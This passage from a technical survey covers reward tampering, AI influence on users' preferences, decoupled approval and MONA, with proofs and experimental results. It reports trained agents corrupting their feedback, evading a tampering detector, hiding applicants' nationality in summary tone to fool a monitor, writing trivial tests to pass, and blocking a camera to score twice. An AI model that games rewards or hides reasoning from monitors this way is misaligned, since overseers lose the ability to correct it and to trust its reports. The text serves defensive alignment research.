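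In RLHF, developers could approximate the counterfactual by training the reward model on ratings from a separate group of users who talk only to the reference policy. The trained policy could not affect those ratings unless the groups influenced each other. However, the reward model would then learn only from the reference policy's responses, and Wolf and colleagues' experiments suggest that this would lose much of the benefit of retraining.

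A counterfactual agent may also ignore a real correction. Suppose a user sees the trained assistant delete a file and decides to penalise deletions. The user might not have made that correction if the safe policy had acted instead, because it would have deleted nothing.

As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either construction with an agent that ignores possible changes to the learning process. The agent would then have no reason to stop users from replacing a faulty learning process with one that always returns the current reward function.

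### Pressing the user for answers

Both constructions leave the agent with a reason to seek information. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for current-reward-function agents, the only instrumental goal a direct learning agent can have for the feedback is to make it more informative. A counterfactual agent can likewise have an incentive to seek better evidence about the counterfactual reward function. This incentive is often useful because it leads the agent to ask what the user wants, but it might also lead the agent to interrogate the user forcefully.

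Suppose the agent in the gridworld has 10 steps left, can deliver an object immediately, and earns 1 point per step after learning which object the user wants. If the user is busy for the next 5 steps, interrupting now is worth 10 points and waiting is worth 5. A direct learning agent would wait if it thought interrupting would probably do the user more than 5 points of harm, but its prior would have to include reward functions that count this harm. A coding assistant could similarly learn faster by reading a user's private messages, without changing what the user wants.

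### When the user's preferences themselves change

Direct learning assumes that one intended reward function exists before the agent acts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* drops this assumption. It represents the user's state of mind as a parameter $\theta_t$ in a decision process, and the agent's actions can change this parameter. Each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and these functions may rank the same actions differently.

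In the main example, an AI system can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially gives this −100 points and gives 10 points for doing nothing. Seeing the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points for more and −100 for doing nothing. Over 10 steps, the totals depend on whose preferences count:

| Judge | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
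| Bob as he is at each step | 800 | 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 1,000 | 100 |

Including Bob's state of mind in the environment's state leaves open who should judge, since scoring each step by his preferences at that step is just the option in the first row.

The eight objectives mentioned in the previous section differ in whose preferences count:

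| Objective | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each step | Can reward making users easier to satisfy |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores the user's earlier objections |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the user would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development |
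| Constrained real-time | Those held at each step, with no influence on how they develop | Often permits little but inaction |
| Myopic | Those held now, for the next step only | Reduces capability, and some influence pays off at once |
| Privileged | One set chosen by the designers | Requires the right choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

The paper likens standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Current-reward-function optimization resembles the initial-reward objective. A counterfactual reward function with inaction as the safe policy resembles natural shifts.

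An agent that counts only a person's initial preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. An agent serving his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and remain one, although this changes his preferences and makes him unhappy. The agent gains nothing from the change itself, which is a side effect of his becoming a poet.

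Changing how far ahead the agent plans does not solve the problem either. The paper proves, for a simple class of cases, that real-time reward favours influence when the horizon is long enough and the user's new preferences allow a higher average reward. In Bob's case, influence becomes worthwhile from the third step. A horizon of one step would prevent this, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click immediately and reduces trust later.

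The paper proposes ParetoUD, which permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the user could come to have. It then chooses a permitted policy that no other permitted policy beats under every function. This rules out losses like the one the child accepted in the earlier example, which was a loss under every candidate function. In Bob's case, inaction is the only permitted policy.

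A second example has the same mathematical structure. A tired woman doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer in this example and object to the conspiracy theories in the first, so no objective based only on the mathematical structure can give the answer they want in both cases. A richer model might distinguish the two, but according to the paper, designers probably couldn't include everything relevant. The problem arises even in the paper's very simple examples, where the designers are assumed to know all the possible reward functions and how they change, so it doesn't come from a lack of data about what people want.

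Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that people partly construct their preferences through interaction, including when someone asks about them. In an experiment they cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than its mortality rate, although the probabilities were identical. If so, a direct learning agent can affect the answer by how it phrases the question. Kanwal and Tran propose regulating how AI systems influence the development of preferences, so that changes are coherent, have the person's considered approval and do not result from manipulation. Someone still has to decide which influence counts as manipulation, and the eight objectives also required this kind of judgement.

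*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to a population, where people also influence each other. This would make a counterfactual reward function harder to estimate, because even people who never use an AI system may adopt preferences from those who do.

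## Decoupled approval

Both constructions in the previous section require a lot from designers. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a much smaller change to ordinary training. The agent can still corrupt its feedback, but at every step it draws two actions from its policy, carries out one and learns only from feedback on the other.

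### A decision process with corrupt feedback

Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, define the setting. It starts from an ordinary MDP with a true reward $r(s,a)$, which the designers use only to judge the finished agent. The agent learns from a separate feedback signal. In state $s$ it takes an action $a$ and also submits a query $k$, which is a question to whoever gives the feedback. The true answer is $\delta(s,k)$. Meanwhile the action moves the environment to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives

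$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

where $c$ is the corruption function. Because $c$ depends on $s'$, the agent's action can change the feedback it receives. The designers choose $\delta$, for example by deciding whom to ask and what to ask them, but the environment determines $c$.

Uesato and colleagues use approval as the feedback. Each query $k$ is an action, and the feedback $\delta(s,k)$ is higher the more the supervisor would like the agent to take that action in state $s$. The supervisor is supposed to take long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step (myopic optimization). The theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough for this to maximize the true reward over the whole task.

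If $c$ could be anything, no agent could learn reliably, by the impossibility result for corrupted rewards. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is additive and query-independent:

$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}$$

Each state adds a fixed number to the feedback, whatever the query was. A button that raises every score by 5 satisfies this condition. (Another way around the impossibility result is to give the agent better information about the feedback channel. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models a single verified record for this purpose, and finds that what a model can work out and what it then does can come apart.)

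### The algorithm and its proof

The policy-gradient version repeats these steps, starting from a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$:

1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It samples an action $a$ from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$ and, independently, a query $k$ from the same distribution.
3. It carries out $a$, and the environment moves to $s'$.
4. It receives the possibly corrupted approval of the query, $\tilde d = c(s',k,\delta(s,k))$.
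5. It updates its parameters by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.

The update in step 5 changes the probability of the query and does not use the action the agent carried out. If the agent always queried its own action, so that $k = a$, the update would be an ordinary policy gradient with approval as the reward.

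The proof that corruption drops out takes two lines. Under the assumption, the average update in state $s$ is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because $s'$ depends on $a$, and $a$ is independent of $k$. Its second factor is zero, since

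$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big] = \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k\mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The remaining term is the update the agent would have received without corruption. In ordinary training $k = a$, so $c_{s'}$ and the gradient are correlated, and the expectation of their product does not factor.

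Decoupled approval doesn't require the supervisor to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues compare the algorithm to a slower one in which the agent describes each action to a supervisor and waits for a score before acting, so that no action can corrupt its own score. Decoupling has a similar effect, but the agent doesn't have to wait for a score before it acts.

Uesato and colleagues prove that, for a policy that mixes two fixed policies, the average update never lowers the expected approval. They can't prove that training a neural network reaches the best policy, although the same is true of ordinary policy gradients on uncorrupted feedback.

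### Honest work worth 1, tampering worth 0

Suppose a policy can either do honest work, which merits an approval of 1, or tamper, which merits 0 but adds 5 to any feedback given at that step. The policy currently tampers half the time.

In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback on the action it took. Honest work scores 1 and tampering scores $0 + 5 = 5$, so the agent learns to tamper more often. With decoupling, the agent tampers half the time whichever option it queries, so the average bonus is 2.5 for both options. A query about honest work then scores 3.5 and one about tampering scores 2.5, which is the same gap of 1 as without corruption.

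The table adds two kinds of tampering that violate the assumption:

| Effect of tampering | Training | Average score, honest work | Average score, tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 5 to any feedback | Ordinary | 1 | 5 |
| Adds 5 to any feedback | Decoupled | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Adds 5 only to queries about tampering | Decoupled | 1 | 2.5 |
| Replaces any feedback with 5 | Decoupled | 3 | 2.5 |

Decoupling fails in the third row. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandizing if it raises the feedback on queries about that action. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good.

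Even then, decoupling helps as long as the action is rare. If the policy tampers with probability $p$, a query about tampering scores $5p$ on average, which stays below 1 until $p$ reaches 20%. Training makes tampering rarer below that point and more common above it. The coding assistant from earlier sections starts at $p = 1/10{,}000$ and gains 10 points from tampering, so its average bonus is 0.001, which a small difference in approval can outweigh. To reinforce tampering by chance, as happened in ordinary training, the assistant would also have to tamper and query tampering in the same session, which happens once in 100 million sessions instead of once in 10,000. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a guarantee of this kind may be provable when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work.

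In the last row, the order is still right but the signal is weaker. When tampering replaces the feedback with a constant, only the steps without tampering carry information, so the gap shrinks to $1-p$. The gap is 0.01 at $p = 0.99$ and zero at $p = 1$, where the policy tampers every time and learns nothing.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The second algorithm keeps a table of values $Q(s,k)$ and moves the value of each queried action towards the feedback it receives. It usually takes and queries the action with the highest value, and occasionally tries another. The obvious version, which samples the action and the query separately, can still learn to tamper.

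The action taken and the action queried are independent only for a given policy, and the policy changes during training. Suppose tampering makes up 10% of both the actions taken and the actions queried in the first half of training, and 90% of both in the second. In the first half, the average feedback is 1.5 for honest work and 0.5 for tampering. In the second half, the averages are 5.5 and 4.5. Honest work scores 1 point higher in each half, but most queries about honest work come from the first half, when scores are low, and most queries about tampering come from the second. Over all of training, honest work averages 1.9 and tampering averages 4.1.

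Uesato and colleagues correct for this by dividing each update by the probability of the query. In the example, both halves then count equally and the averages return to 3.5 and 2.5. They prove that, with this correction, the differences between the learned values converge to the differences in true approval. The policy-gradient version needs no correction because the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$ already divides by the probability.

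To test this, they ran each algorithm 100 times on a two-action problem much like the one above, in which tampering added 10. The corrected algorithm preferred the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without the correction this happened in 15% of runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

The same problem could affect iterated RLHF. If developers trained one reward model on numerical scores pooled from several rounds, the rounds with the most tampering would supply most of the scores for tampering, and the reward model could rank responses in the wrong order even though every round was decoupled. Pairwise comparisons would avoid this if the same additive corruption affected both responses, because it would cancel out.

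### Experiments in REALab

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues knew of no earlier experiments that used neural networks to study tampering incentives. They used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar and colleagues built for the purpose. The simulator stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push, carry or throw, so rewards have no protected channel. Moving one block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other corrupts every later reading too.

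In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each and can unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the observed feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
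| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training on rewards from a protected channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients disturbed them at the same rate.

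Much of the improvement came from training myopically on approval, before decoupling was added. Ordinary agents went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, while agents trained myopically on approval collected apples and tampered only when their route took them past a block. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering under policy gradients but raised the score by only 0.3. That increase could be chance, because each agent had only two training runs and scores differed by up to 1 point between runs.

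The approval agents also received unusually good feedback, because it came from the last-row agent's network, which had learned from the true rewards. The experiment therefore tests whether decoupling protects good feedback from corruption, but not whether people could provide feedback that good.

An agent penalized for detected tampering can learn to evade the detector. The detector caught every previously unseen case of tampering by an ordinary agent. But when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered without being detected in 46% of episodes.

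In a second task, they gave the supervisor a penalty for tampering. All the approval agents, with or without decoupling, then tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for ordinary training. Decoupling made a larger difference in 1,000 small random environments where corruption was large and hard to avoid. The decoupled agent earned at least 80% of its supervisor's return in every environment, while the approval agent without decoupling did so in 35% of them.

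Imitation learning fared worse when demonstrations passed through the blocks, with one method losing about half its score and another about three quarters. A constant shift doesn't change the ranking of approval scores, but it turns the code for one demonstrated action into the code for another.

### What returns of the bounds

If corruption is additive and does not depend on the query, the agent learns on average as if it received $\delta(s,k)$, a fixed proxy. Within each state, the KL and chi-squared bounds then limit how far the policy's gain in approval can exceed its gain in true value. The relevant error is the supervisor's, so if the supervisor overrates confident answers, the policy will learn to give them, as it would with a frozen reward model that overrated them.

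The guarantee covers what the agent learns from the scores, but the scores stay corrupted. In the two-option example, a policy that tampers with probability $p$ receives average feedback of $1 + 4p$ on the actions it carries out, while its true approval is $1 - p$. As training brings $p$ down from one half to zero, the observed average falls from 3 to 1 and the true approval doubles from 0.5 to 1. A team that judged progress by the training curve would conclude that the policy was getting worse and might stop the run. To apply the bounds, designers have to measure approval, at least on a sample, through a channel the policy can't influence.

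A sealed reward copy also needs such a channel, but for every score. Decoupling is useful when that is impractical, for instance because the supervisor works inside the environment the agent acts on.

### Where language models fit badly

A language model's response is usually both the action and what the grader judges. Decoupling would mean sampling two responses to each prompt, sending one to the user and having a grader score the other. This protects against some kinds of influence. For example, if the user is also the grader, a compliment in the first response may put them in a generous mood and lead them to give 5 extra points to any second response, but this bonus cancels out on average.

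Decoupled approval does not help when a response misleads its own grader. A false claim that a bug is fixed raises the response's score whenever a grader reads it, whatever the model sent to the user. This is query-dependent corruption, and it is worse than in the earlier example because the bonus no longer depends on what the agent carried out. If honest work merits 1 and a misleading report merits 0 but gains 5, both decoupled and ordinary training score the honest work 1 and the misleading report 5, however rarely the model misleads.

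A lasting change in the user's opinions also violates the assumption. If the assistant has persuaded a user that error handling is clutter, the user will score code without it higher and code with it lower, so no single constant describes the shift.

For a coding assistant, the grader would have to judge a session that never took place. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval is harder to give for actions the agent doesn't carry out, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences. Developers could run the queried session in a separate environment and score the result, but the assistant could raise that score by editing the scoring script there, so developers would still have to protect the script.

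Decoupling would not prevent the amplified bias that Hahm and colleagues found either. Their labels contained no corruption for decoupling to remove, and the queries would still come from the same policy, with the same link between bias and quality.

### MONA

The main successor to decoupled approval is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which keeps the myopic optimization and drops the separate query. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, targets "multi-step reward hacking", in which getting an undeserved reward requires a combination of at least two steps, such as writing easy tests and then passing them.

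At each step $i$, the agent chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards from all later steps. Here no later reward reaches back to $a_i$, so any foresight has to come from the overseer, who must judge the action without seeing what it led to.

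Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its immediate reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It may therefore still try to mislead the overseer about the current step, but it has no reason to prepare an opportunity for tampering later. Uesato and colleagues saw this behaviour in their approval agents, which tampered when they passed a block but never went looking for one.

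### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same reward at each step, but only ordinary reinforcement learning passed later rewards back to earlier steps.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, though not for coverage, and the program's reward was mainly the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The policy thus writes part of its own proxy, and easy tests are a source of reward drift. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward but did better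 on held-out tests, in ten training runs per method. (The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.)

In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In this invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Since a correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one $-1$, a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. The ordinary agent scored higher by hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, which the monitor did not detect. It described the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then used the tone to decide. The MONA agent reached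 about 0.4, and changing the nationality in an application did not affect its decisions.

The monitor seems to have mattered little here. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone. They suspect that the model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training.

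The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both in and collect two rewards. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents didn't. MONA also removed this behavior from a policy that initially blocked the camera every time, so it does more than prevent agents from discovering the exploit.

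### Approval that depends on outcomes

An overseer who can't foresee the effect of an action might prefer to try it out. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make a decision from each summary, and used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. They describe the method as conceptually related to decoupled approval, since the agent can no longer coordinate with its later self. The agent instead learned to coordinate with the frozen model by again encoding nationality in the tone of the summary.

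They therefore rank ways of giving approval by how much each depends on outcomes. At the safe end, overseers approve an action only if it would help them finish the task themselves. This is also the most restrictive option, because the agent can't use a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out. In the middle, overseers predict how useful the action will be to the agent without watching what happens next. At the other end, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real environment and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction market could reintroduce the problem, because traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward.

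### What MONA costs and leaves unsolved

MONA does not address reward hacking within a single step, such as flattery in a single reply. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that looks up the expected outputs of its tests. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate. If they treat a coding assistant's whole session as one step, MONA has no effect because there is no later reward to cut off.

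The restriction that makes MONA safer also reduces its performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. But they prove that if approval equals the long-run value of continuing with some expert's policy, the MONA agent does at least as well as that expert. The agent can exceed its overseer by only one step of improvement at a time, whereas ordinary training has no such limit.

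In Camera Dropbox, agents with noisy approval needed to plan several steps ahead to solve the task reliably, and longer planning brought them closer to the point where they learned to block the camera. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking. They recommended improving monitoring first. Wang and colleagues have since listed MONA among the remedies for deception by AI agents.

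It is not yet known whether a learned overseer can replace the ideal one in practice. Heath (2026) made a first attempt in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Using the original team's released data, he calculated that ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. He then trained classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

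Heath attributes the low figure to too little training, which is plausible because that run had 1,536 steps and the original experiments had about a million. But if the agent was undertrained, the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Blocking the camera and scoring twice takes more skill than pushing in one box, and an agent that usually fails at the easier task has had little chance to attempt the harder one.
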